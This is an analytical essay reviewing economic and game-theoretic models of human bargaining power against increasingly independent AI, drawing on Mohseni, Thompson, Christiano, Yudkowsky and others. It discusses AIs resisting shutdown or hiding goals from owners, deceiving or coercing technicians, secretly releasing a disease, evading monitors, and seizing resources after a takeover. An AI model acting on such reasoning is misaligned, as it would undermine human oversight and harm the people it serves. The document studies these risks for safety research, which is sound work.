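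In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil money generally makes governments authoritarian. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't separate the effect of oil from the countries' other differences, so they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and looked at whether each became less democratic as it came to depend more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy. Their design is better for finding out what oil does to a given country, so the general claim is weakly supported.

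It may still do so in some countries. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) uses an economic model to explain why some societies stay stuck with bad institutions. In the model, an elite extends secure property rights to others when the investment that would follow is worth more to the elite than what it could take from them. Societies are more likely to stay stuck if their raw materials are more valuable and their elite is smaller. An economy with extremely valuable chips and a handful of owners would resemble that case. But the model is about rights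 that rulers haven't granted yet, and taking away rights that millions of people already use may be much harder.

Even undemocratic oil states don't all neglect their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxing AI use before governments lose the motive to, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in Oman's child mortality.

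A more basic limit of the evidence from oil is that it only shows what can happen when a state stops needing its people's taxes. Every oil state has still needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who have families in the country and can refuse orders. An AI-run state might not need these workers either, and Drago and Laine think this would make the problem worse than anything seen in oil states. They also point out that oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving.

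A more hopeful difference is that much of the wealth from AI is flowing to the United States, which has had elections and independent courts for more than two centuries. Norway's experience and Masi and Ricciuti's findings suggest that having such institutions before the wealth arrives could matter a great deal.

### If the owners stay in charge

If AI remains a tool, its owners gain the leverage that everyone else loses. In Mohseni's example, a small group controls a chokepoint, something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere. The group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, while the rest of the population has to rely on goodwill much earlier.

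Votes and shares could protect the others. A Norwegian whose $300,000 share of the oil fund earned 4% a year would receive $12,000 without working, and a public fund that owned part of the AI industry would grow as the industry did. Such a fund would also give a government a reason to keep AI profitable, but no reason to ignore its citizens as long as they could vote it out.

But shares and votes are conventions too. A share is worth something because a court will make the company pay its owner, and a vote matters because officials carry out the result. Today, a few powerful people who wanted to ignore both would need the cooperation of thousands of judges, police officers and soldiers. If machines did those jobs and obeyed their owners, the same few people would need far less human help. Control over the machines that enforce the law may therefore matter more than ownership of the machines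 that make things.

Governments can still constrain AI developers, because the developers have staff, bank accounts and data centres that governments can reach. Waymo needed approval from California's regulators to expand. California also passed a law on the most advanced AI systems in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. According to Salib and Goldstein, the law requires companies to test whether their systems could give expert help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

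Rules like these apply to companies. Salib and Goldstein expect them to fail once AIs can operate without human oversight, because a fine or a lost permit would have little effect on an AI that has left its owner's control. If the owners stay in control, the rules can keep working for as long as the owners need something that a government can take away.

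## Bargaining power: being needed and being able to impose costs

People have two possible sources of leverage over a very capable AI: withholding something it needs and imposing a cost on it. Two economic models show how much each could help them. Mohseni's model supports a bleak view of people's prospects once AI can do without them. In Henry Thompson's more hopeful model (2025, revised June 2026), even an AI that cares nothing for people may have reasons to leave them part of what they produce. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on an economics blog, welcomed Thompson's paper as a start on a formal literature that people who predict doom had mostly failed to produce.

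### What a bargain guarantees

Suppose a shopkeeper earns $1,000 a week until a gang threatens to burn down the shop. They settle on the shopkeeper paying the gang $400 a week. Both sides prefer this to a fire, which would leave the shopkeeper with no income and the gang with no payments. But the shopkeeper is $400 a week worse off than if the gang had never come.

The *disagreement point* is what each party would have if bargaining failed, which for the shopkeeper is nothing. In bargaining theory, each party gets at least its disagreement point, but Mohseni stresses that this point can be worse than what the party had before the two met. People could therefore reach a peaceful agreement with AI, have good reason to accept it, and still end up poorer than they were before AI existed. Bargaining could also break down without war, and people would still lose if the AI outbid them for land and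 energy.

### How much an uncaring AI would give up

In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Four numbers matter most:

- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people's cooperation. Its dependence is 1 − *θ*.
- *γ* is the cost that people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
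- *x*ₕ is the share of the resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *α* is the AI's care, the weight it gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1.

People also need some share just to keep working. Assume that this is no larger than *x*ₕ.

Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people could produce 100 units with all the resources and people's full cooperation, but only 70 without people. If it gave people 20% of the resources in return for their cooperation, it would produce 80 units, 10 more than without them. If it gave them 30%, it would produce 70 and gain nothing. It would therefore be willing to give them up to 30%, which is 1 − *θ*. If people could also destroy 15 units of output when talks failed, the AI would have only 55 units without a deal, so it would be willing to give them up to 45%.

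In general, an uncaring AI leaves people as well off as before only if

*x*ₕ < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

The share *x*ₕ can be small because AI also makes people more productive. If they get ten times as much from each acre and machine as before, they need only a tenth of the resources to live equally well. The table uses this value, 0.1.

| Independence *θ* | Most the AI would give if people can't hurt it | Cost *γ* people must be able to impose |
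|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | Anything above 0 |
| 0.95 | 5% | More than 0.05 |
| 1 | Nothing | More than 0.1 |

So if people can't impose any cost, exchange stops protecting them once the AI is 90% independent, well before it can do without them entirely. Comparative advantage doesn't change this, because it implies only that people still add something, which keeps *θ* below 1. To be protected, they must add more than the share they live on.

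The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much as before, with or without people's help, so it would lose the same fraction of its output by working alone. Capability still matters indirectly, through *γ*, because the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output.

### Getting a good price

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but people may still get a bad one. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working or enough to match what they would have after a breakdown, whichever is more. Suppose people need 10% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI but will keep working for 5%. On Mohseni's scale of human welfare, life before AI scores 0.63 and life on 5% scores 0.39. If a breakdown would halve their welfare to 0.32, they will accept the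 5%, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

This can make exchange fail much sooner. In one of Mohseni's examples, people need a third of the resources, so a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI is about 67% independent. But the AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more independent, and people fall below their old standard of living when the AI is only about 34% independent. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.

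Several AIs competing for people's help would bid the price up, but never above 1 − *θ*. If each AI could produce 95% of its output alone (*θ* = 0.95), none would offer more than 5% of its output for that help.

Competition among people pushes the price down. Suppose an AI can't run without repair crews, and two towns can each supply them. Each town had a welfare of 50 before AI and would fall to 20 without a deal. If one town asks for a welfare of 40, the other can win the contract by asking for 39, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 20, where neither gains anything from a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens whenever identical groups compete to supply the same input, however badly the AI needs it. To gain from the AI's dependence, the towns would have to control a *chokepoint*, for example by agreeing to bargain as one.

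The same result complicates plans to restrain AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control can create leverage, but only for whoever holds it. In Mohseni's example, an elite of 5% of the population holds a chokepoint and needs no care from the AI until *θ* passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's care to be at least 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap comes from two of Mohseni's assumptions, that the elite has more bargaining power and that it has less to lose from a breakdown. With the same advantages, everyone else would also need no care when *θ* is 0.5.

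### How much care could replace leverage

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, they depend on its care. Mohseni calculates how much care they would need. Let *κ* be the AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves of its own goal with all the resources. Leaving people the share *x*ₕ costs the AI *κx*ₕ of its goal and gives people a welfare of 0.632 (the 0.63 above). The AI gives people's welfare a weight of *α* and its own goal a weight of 1 − *α*, so this is worthwhile only if

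*α* × 0.632 ≥ (1 − *α*) × *κx*ₕ,

which rearranges to

*α* ≥ *κx*ₕ ÷ (*κx*ₕ + 0.632).

This level of care is a minimum. An AI that only just prefers leaving people *x*ₕ to leaving them nothing would prefer some smaller gift even more, because the first acre does people more good than the last. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it picks the share it likes best, and it must care more about people before that share reaches *x*ₕ.

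| Capability *κ* | Share people need | Minimum care | Care needed if the AI chooses the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the second row, capability has grown a hundredfold while people's needs have stayed the same, and the AI has to care almost exclusively about people. In the third row, people's needs have shrunk as fast as capability has grown, and the AI has to care no more than it did at the start.

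The individual values mean little because they depend on the units used to measure an AI's success. The trend towards 1 holds in any units, but only if the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as it grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. Mohseni looked at cases where the AI was nearly independent, held most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm. The median care required was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

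An AI might also care about a poor proxy for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If this proxy rises only half as much as people's real welfare, an AI that gives it a weight of 0.9 would bargain exactly like one that gives real welfare a weight of 0.82.

People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as live comfortably. An AI that accepts correction risks having to abandon its goal, so it must care about people to some degree to accept it, even if its goal takes few resources. More effective oversight requires a more caring AI. If people value control as much as consumption, and full control gives them a 50% chance of correcting the AI, its level of care must be at least 0.5. If that chance is 90%, the minimum rises to 0.64.

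Care also has to last as developers copy and modify AI systems. If caring AIs leave people 10% of their resources and uncaring ones keep everything, the uncaring ones grow faster unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. Suppose monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take away 40% of their resources. The average penalty is 20%, and the uncaring AIs die out. If the monitors catch only a fifth, the average penalty drops to 8% and the uncaring AIs take over. Using caring AIs as the monitors makes the system fragile, because they catch fewer uncaring AIs as their own numbers shrink. If they catch half when nearly all AIs are caring, and that rate falls in proportion to the caring share of the population, the uncaring AIs win once they make up more than half of the population.

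Having one AI among several that cares a lot about people wouldn't solve this problem. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about people to different degrees, each prefers to let another do the giving. The most caring AI gives the most and therefore grows the slowest, so its share of the world's resources shrinks, along with its ability to help.

### A promise that a stronger AI could break

Even if both sides would gain from a deal, they may not reach it if the AI is growing stronger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war destroys things, there is usually some settlement that both states would prefer to fighting. One reason they fight anyway is that a rising power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that this *commitment problem* would be especially severe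 between people and AI, because AI capabilities could rise quickly and in sudden jumps.

Suppose people and an AI share an income of 1 unit a year for ten years. If they fight now, each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, but the war destroys 20% of every year's income. Each side can therefore expect 0.4 units a year, or 4 units in total. An equal split would give each side 5 units, so both should prefer peace.

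But suppose that after the first year the AI would win a war 90% of the time. People could then expect only 0.08 a year from fighting, and the AI would have no reason to give them more. If people keep the peace now, they can get at most the whole income for one year and 0.08 in each of the other nine, or 1.72 units. They would do better to fight now, even though the AI would like to promise them an equal split and both sides would gain if people could trust it.

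*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown in several settings. One is a dispute over something that gives its holder power, such as high ground. Goldstein thinks an off-switch would have the same effect, because an AI that let people install one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

In Mohseni's version, people can stop the development of stronger AI instead of going to war. They do so whenever they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one, even if continuing could have made both sides better off. In one set of examples, people halt development wastefully in this way in 65% of situations when the AI has no care. The figure rises to 86% at a care of 0.8, because people already have a better deal to lose. It falls to zero once care passes about 0.995.

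If the AI could bind itself to future terms, people would never halt development wastefully. But a commitment device would have to keep binding the AI even though the AI might later outthink whoever enforced the terms. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while people can still stop the transition, because the AI will have more say over the terms later.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. That looks difficult if the rivals are sure it would trample them. If they are uncertain, modest safeguards could reassure them enough that they don't attack first. The same could be true of people facing an AI whose goals they don't know.

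### What Mohseni assumes

Mohseni proves the condition for exchange, the minimum level of care and the chokepoint result within the model. But the conclusion that people lose leverage depends on the assumptions that AI's independence grows with its capability and that the cost people can impose shrinks relative to what AI produces. Mohseni also assumes that AI will gain bargaining power and that a breakdown will become more costly for people. The results about copying depend on the assumption that AIs keeping more resources spread faster.

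If new tasks that only people can do kept appearing, *θ* might never come close to 1, and exchange could protect people indefinitely. The algebra doesn't determine whether such tasks will keep appearing. The evidence on robots and supply chains is much more relevant to that question.

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, the structures that supply animal cells with energy, descend from bacteria and have lived inside larger cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partners survive because the host still needs them or controls their reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

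### Why a much stronger AI might hold back

Thompson starts with an AI that people can still punish, then removes people's advantages one at a time. The AI wants zinc that people own, and can buy it or steal it. Suppose it gains 30 by buying, gains 50 by stealing if nobody reacts, and loses 20 if people punish the theft, while people lose 40 from the theft. If they would lose only 10 by punishing the AI, they will do it. The AI can work this out in advance, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 60 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals the zinc.

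So people must be both able and willing to punish the AI. Mohseni's *γ* measures only the damage people could do, not whether they would choose to do it. An AI could also steal small amounts without consequences. If each theft did people 5 units of harm and punishing it did them 10, no single theft would be worth punishing, even though ten thefts would do 50. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. People who expected more thefts might still punish the first to deter the rest.

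In Thompson's next cases, the AI is too strong to punish, but if it takes too much, it could still lose people to a rival or ruin their future output. If it has no rivals, it may behave like the "stationary bandit" that Mancur Olson describes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Unlike a bandit passing through, who takes everything, one who stays to rule a territory does better by collecting taxes and leaving people a reason to produce.

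Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after that, and *T* what it could collect every year as a tax. Let *δ* be the AI's patience, the value it puts on a unit next year compared with one now. A tax for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The tax is at least as good if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

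Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year, the AI can tax away 40, and people robbed of everything produce only 5 tonnes a year afterward. The condition becomes 95*δ* ≥ 60, so *δ* must be at least about 0.63. An AI could prefer 65 tonnes now to 100 next year and still gain more by taxing people than by ruining them. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, since it can make backups and doesn't have to grow old.

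But *δ* must also reflect the AI's risk of losing power. An AI with a patience of 0.95 and a 40% chance of being overthrown each year should act as if *δ* were 0.57 and take everything. Olson makes the same point about dictators who expect a short reign.

Thompson warns that designing short-sighted AIs, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could therefore encourage them to seize whatever they can. But patient AIs pose a danger too. Saklakov (2026) argues in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that the more an AI values the future, the more it gains by removing the ongoing risk that people will shut it down.

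Payment in advance matters most in Thompson's bleakest case, in which the AI has only one chance to take anything. A similar method has worked for people facing stronger neighbours. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes how producers in precolonial west central Africa used credit to make middlemen who could have robbed them prefer trade to plunder.

An AI that pays in advance has to wait for the goods, so it will do so only if it is patient enough. If the zinc will be worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people would be worth 30, the AI must value a later unit at least 0.6 (30/50) times as much as a present one.

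### When the AI no longer wants what people make

Apart from punishment, all these reasons for restraint depend on the AI wanting what people will produce. The tax example represents this dependence with *s*, the AI's yearly income after it has ruined the people. Thompson assumes that *s* is less than the tax, but *s* rises if the AI has robots that can work the mines once the people have gone.

| Zinc per year after taking everything | Patience needed to prefer a tax of 40 |
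|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | 0.63 |
| 20 tonnes | 0.75 |
| 35 tonnes | 0.92 |
| 40 tonnes or more | No amount is enough |

Once robots can mine as much as the AI could have collected in tax, even an extremely patient AI does better by taking the mines. Similarly, the AI would have no reason to pay people in advance and wait if it could get zinc worth 50 by putting the same effort into its own mines. Fleeing to a rival AI helps people only if the rival wants their work.

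Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that an AI may have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc, such as designing spacecraft. Like Smith's argument about jobs, this one is much weaker once the AI can easily build more machines.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly, in the paper's conclusion, and suggests that it would have "little reason to steal". That may be true of an AI that has no use for anything people own, but a self-sufficient AI could still want people's property.

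Thompson adds that if such an AI harmed people by accident, for example through pollution, they might be able to pay it to stop. A larger harm would give them more reason to pay. But an AI that wanted nothing people had would turn down any payment.

The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different standards. Mohseni asks whether people will be as well off as before AI, while Thompson asks whether they can avoid losing everything. In the tax example, people keep 60 of their 100 tonnes. If they made 80 tonnes before the AI arrived, Mohseni can count this as a loss even though Thompson can count it as a catastrophe avoided. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could describe a slave-owner who keeps slaves healthy so that they work harder.

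Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. For an AI that wants people's property but not their work, the first failure is enough, because leaving and patience no longer protect anyone. Mohseni's condition implies the same when *θ* equals 1. In both models, people lose the leverage of being needed once an AI closes its supply chain, but they keep any leverage that comes from being able to impose costs.

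### Keeping the power to impose costs

Thomas Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, that the power to do damage becomes bargaining power only if the other side expects the damage and can avoid it by complying. A threat to destroy an AI whatever it does gives it no reason to cooperate. People would therefore need to make clear what they wanted, be able to tell whether the AI had done it, and convince the AI that they would hold back if it had.

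A threat also has to target something the AI values. Schelling notes that drivers get their way at a junction by threatening a collision, which doesn't work against a vehicle with nobody in it. An AI with many copies might care very little about losing one of them.

Growth makes threats weaker. Suppose people could destroy 40% of a fully independent AI's output. If that output doubled every year and they could do no more damage than before, they could destroy only 10% of it after two years. That would no longer be enough for people who needed a tenth of all resources. But if the same growth also halved the share they needed each year, they would need only 2.5%, and the threat would still work. That share couldn't keep halving for ever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

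A threat that grew with the AI would last longer. If public institutions could switch off a fifth of all computing capacity, however much there was, *γ* would stay near 0.2. They would have to extend that power to each new data centre that companies or AIs built, and be willing to accept the consequences of using it.

The AI would also have a reason to end the threat. Mohseni points out that if people's only leverage is the harm they can do, the AI would be better off without them. Powell shows that a state may choose to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose an AI gives up 8% of its output every year to avoid trouble with people. If it lost half a year's output in a single conflict that ended the threat for good, it would make up the loss in a little over six years. The threat would last only if such a conflict were much more expensive or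 much less likely to succeed.

This becomes harder as the gap in strength widens. Goldstein limits the analysis of war to AI roughly as powerful as humans, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap grows, and strategic analysis is of little use when one side can crush the other as easily as a person steps on an anthill. People would therefore have to secure this kind of leverage early. While AI companies and their machines still need human workers, those workers could refuse to help build systems that nobody could later restrain.

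## Whether people who are not needed would be left alone

If people lost both kinds of leverage, an AI could harm them without losing anything itself, but it would still need a reason to. The argument's last premise is that the AI wants what people have and gives their welfare too little weight to let them keep it.

### The $77 of sunlight

Some people find comfort in the size of space. The Solar System has vastly more energy and material than the Earth, so a superintelligence could take the rest and leave people their planet. Yudkowsky answers with some arithmetic. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and a planet of radius *r* at a distance *d* from the Sun catches a share of

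*r*² ÷ 4*d*².

The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than half a billionth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault when Yudkowsky wrote, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but the stranger shouldn't expect him to do it.

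So a low price is no reason to buy something one doesn't want. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random $77 gifts, it would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more ways than that to spend $77. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

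The comparison doesn't show that an AI would give people no weight. Arnault has given large sums to charity, and plenty of people would pay $77 to save a species. Yudkowsky was answering only those who think people would be safe even from an AI that didn't care about them. Some readers objected that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is more like a founder asking for a small pension from a company that someone else has taken over. That difference might persuade a new owner with a sense of fairness, but it would matter to an AI only if the AI had a similar sense.

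### When slight care is enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful, because sparing people would take so little that an AI might do it even if it cared about them only very slightly. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by something like one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of what an AI would lose by sparing them would come from developing more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, which Christiano thinks would take more like an extra month than an extra year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

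Christiano also argues that an AI would quite likely care slightly about people. People care a little about animals that can neither help nor threaten them, and an AI's goals would probably come from a messy training process that included a lot of human behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on details of human evolution that AI won't share. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, so it is hard to be confident either way.

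Even if an AI cares slightly about people, the effect depends on how it weighs them against its other goals. If it controlled the Sun's whole output and gave people a billionth of it, they would get more than twice the sunlight the Earth receives. A trillionth wouldn't keep the Earth lit, but it is nearly 500 times the power that human bodies use, so it might keep people alive in artificial habitats. With either share, people would get more as the AI's resources grew.

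But suppose the AI wants paperclips and values humanity's survival as much as a trillion of them. If it could make a thousand trillion paperclips with the Earth's sunlight, it would take the sunlight, no matter how many other stars it owned. Mohseni's result that the care required approaches 1 applies to this kind of AI, because it always has a use for more resources.

An AI might also care about something other than what people want. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but doubts that this would help them. People who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI might similarly replace people with a version of humanity it liked better. And if sparing people would take almost no resources, a slight dislike of them could be as decisive as slight care. Another critic of Christiano's argument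 suggests that an AI with a trace of kindness might also take slight pleasure in dominating others, which could lead to something worse than death.

Christiano doesn't think people would be safe. In the same comment, he guesses that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, mainly because AIs might fight each other. A lone AI could wait a month and lose almost nothing in the long run, but if industry doubles every year, an AI that waits a month will have about 6% less of it than a rival that didn't. Two AIs that both cared slightly about people might therefore ruin the Earth in a race that neither wanted. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first guessed that a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals had a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, then lowered that guess to about 20%.

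### AIs that want little

In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett offers a reason for hope that doesn't depend on AIs caring about people, arguing that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less important. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, someone who hated their policies might have a reason to fight them. Because they don't, they are almost never in anyone's way.

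Barnett expects the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which die when builders clear a forest even though the builders have nothing against them. He replies that people can negotiate and keep agreements, which makes them easier to accommodate, and that they might keep up by enhancing their abilities. AIs might also want a rule that protects the weak, because later AIs could outclass them in turn.

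These are good reasons to think that an AI wouldn't attack people for being rivals, but they are weaker if the AI wants people's land. Hunter-gatherers rarely threatened the farmers, miners and loggers who pushed many of them off their land. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have, so the outcome depends heavily on how much AIs will want.

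*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers may well end up with AIs whose unintended goals take little to satisfy, such as an AI that mainly seeks reward. It recommends that developers consider giving such AIs what they want, as long as they haven't caught the AIs behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one.

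Yudkowsky doubts that all AIs would be modest. If a company's AI left for the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he expects training on such hard problems to make them persistent. Even a lazy AI might decide that the easiest way to get something done was to build a hard-working one.

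It also takes only one ambitious AI to cause trouble. Suppose there are 100 AIs, each with an independent 95% chance of having limited goals. The chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The AIs with limited goals might stop the ambitious ones, but they would need a reason to do so.

### Fewer reasons to lie or coerce

Being useful can be dangerous too. Factory farms cage hens only because people want eggs. Similarly, an AI that depends on 1,000 technicians has a reason to deceive or threaten them if they might refuse to work, but it loses that reason once machines can do the technicians' jobs.

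Barnett also argues that an AI has a reason to hide goals its owner wouldn't like if the owner can modify it or shut it down, and would have much less reason to hide them if nobody could shut it down. Barnett uses this to argue for giving AIs legal rights while they are still weak, but the same reasoning should apply to an AI that has become independent by its own efforts.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replies that AIs deceive people because they want things that people don't want them to have, and that changing the rules only changes what those things are. An AI that wants paperclips can get some without owning property and more if it owns a factory. It might get still more by secretly releasing a disease that killed the people it had to deal with. In Byrnes's example, the AI would double its wealth if it got away with this, but would have a 40% chance of being caught. Even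 if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its original wealth on average.

Barnett answers that in the near term such an attack would damage the economy and provoke retaliation. That is a strong deterrent while people can still punish AI, but not after they lose that ability. An AI strong enough to seize a mine openly wouldn't have to lie about it, but the owners would still lose the mine.

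### People as a reserve

An AI that seems self-sufficient might find out too late that its machines can't replace some part. As AI Impacts argues, an AI that killed everyone before testing its whole supply chain would risk its own survival. An AI might therefore keep people in reserve. They could also serve as the backup that Vinge described, for example after a geomagnetic storm that destroyed most electronics.

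Keeping people would use so little of the AI's resources that even a tiny chance of needing them could justify it. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the AI will one day face a breakdown that only people can repair, and that without them it would lose everything. If keeping people uses a billionth of its resources, the expected loss they prevent is a million times what the AI uses to keep them. It would still be ten times as much if the chance were only one in 100 million.

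But that calculation doesn't determine how many people to keep. If a crew of 10,000 could repair anything, the AI would have no use for the rest of humanity, which is 800,000 times as large. The crew would have to keep practising to preserve its tacit knowledge, so a useful reserve might be a small group of people who spent their lives training for emergencies. The AI could instead store designs, spare machines and frozen embryos, although embryos would take about 20 years to become technicians.

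The AI would also have a reason to guard the reserve closely. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them reliably. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagrees, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If so, the AI could let people live without using many more resources, but it would keep them under constant surveillance.

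Christiano suggests that an AI that had just defeated humanity might spare people as insurance, because it couldn't be sure that its victory was real. It might be in a simulation run by people who had kept control of their own AIs and who planned to reward it if it spared the losers. A one in a million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of the AI's resources would justify using a billionth of those resources to keep people alive. Soares finds some arguments of this type confused, though he accepts that an AI might preserve people in some form in the hope that aliens would give it something in exchange for them.

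### The cell that lost its mitochondria

In the lineage of Mohseni's example, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, mitochondria survived for a very long time as partners that did small jobs, and then vanished. The organism belongs to a group that lives in animals' guts, where there is little oxygen. Mitochondria normally need oxygen to supply energy, so many organisms in such places get their energy in other ways, but they keep shrunken mitochondria for other essential work.

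Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, explain that mitochondria usually assemble clusters of iron and sulphur, which many proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* assembles them outside any mitochondrion, using genes that originally came from bacteria. Karnkowska and Hampl searched its genome for genes associated with mitochondria and found none.

Replacing the mitochondrion's main job wasn't enough by itself, though. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, compared *Monocercomonoides* with its relatives. Two other gut-dwelling species also had no sign of mitochondria, so their common ancestor had probably lost them about 100 million years ago. But *Paratrimastix*, a relative that lives outside animals, has the same bacterial genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion.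 The only essential role of that mitochondrion seems to be supplying small chemical groups that help the cell make an amino acid. The gut-dwellers no longer have that process, and Novák and colleagues suggest that losing it may have allowed them to lose their mitochondria.

So one minor job can keep a partner in place long after its main job has gone. People might likewise still be needed for a while to do the odd jobs that Lee expects robots to leave undone. Karnkowska and Hampl call the loss of such a partner extremely rare, and in 2016 *Monocercomonoides* was the only known organism to have lost its mitochondria. But an AI, unlike evolution, could plan ahead, looking for the last jobs that people do and trying to automate them.

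The comparison also fails because mitochondria can't live outside a cell. They depend on it for food and reproduction, much as farm horses depended on people to feed and breed them, until breeders stopped replacing them. People grow their own food and raise their own children, so they wouldn't disappear just because an AI had no use for them. Something would have to deprive them of land, energy or food.

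### Losing without a fight

That could happen without any violence if, as Mohseni warns, AIs outbid people for the things people need. Suppose a hectare of farmland yields 5 tonnes of wheat a year, and AIs offer $50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels and computers. A farmer who rents the land would have to charge an extra $10,000 a tonne to match that offer. Someone who eats 200 kg of grain a year would then pay an extra $2,000 a year, which is more than the yearly income of hundreds of millions of people.

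As with the cook and her landlord, nobody breaks the law, but people who own nothing can't afford bread, especially if AI has also pushed down their wages. AIs might put their solar collectors in space or in deserts, which are sunny but poor for growing wheat. Either choice would leave more farmland for people. So would the legal limits that Smith favours, as long as governments could still enforce them.

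Pollution could do similar damage to both owners and tenants. Christiano considers it a much more plausible danger than an AI blocking out the Sun. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If an AI economy on Earth doubled that every year with nuclear power, after ten years it would release about 20,000 terawatts of heat, roughly a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. By a simple calculation, that would warm the Earth by about 10°C. Machines could keep running with better cooling, but many people would be unable to grow food or work outdoors. Moving the industry into space would avoid most of the heat, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth fit to live on would delay an AI by roughly a month.
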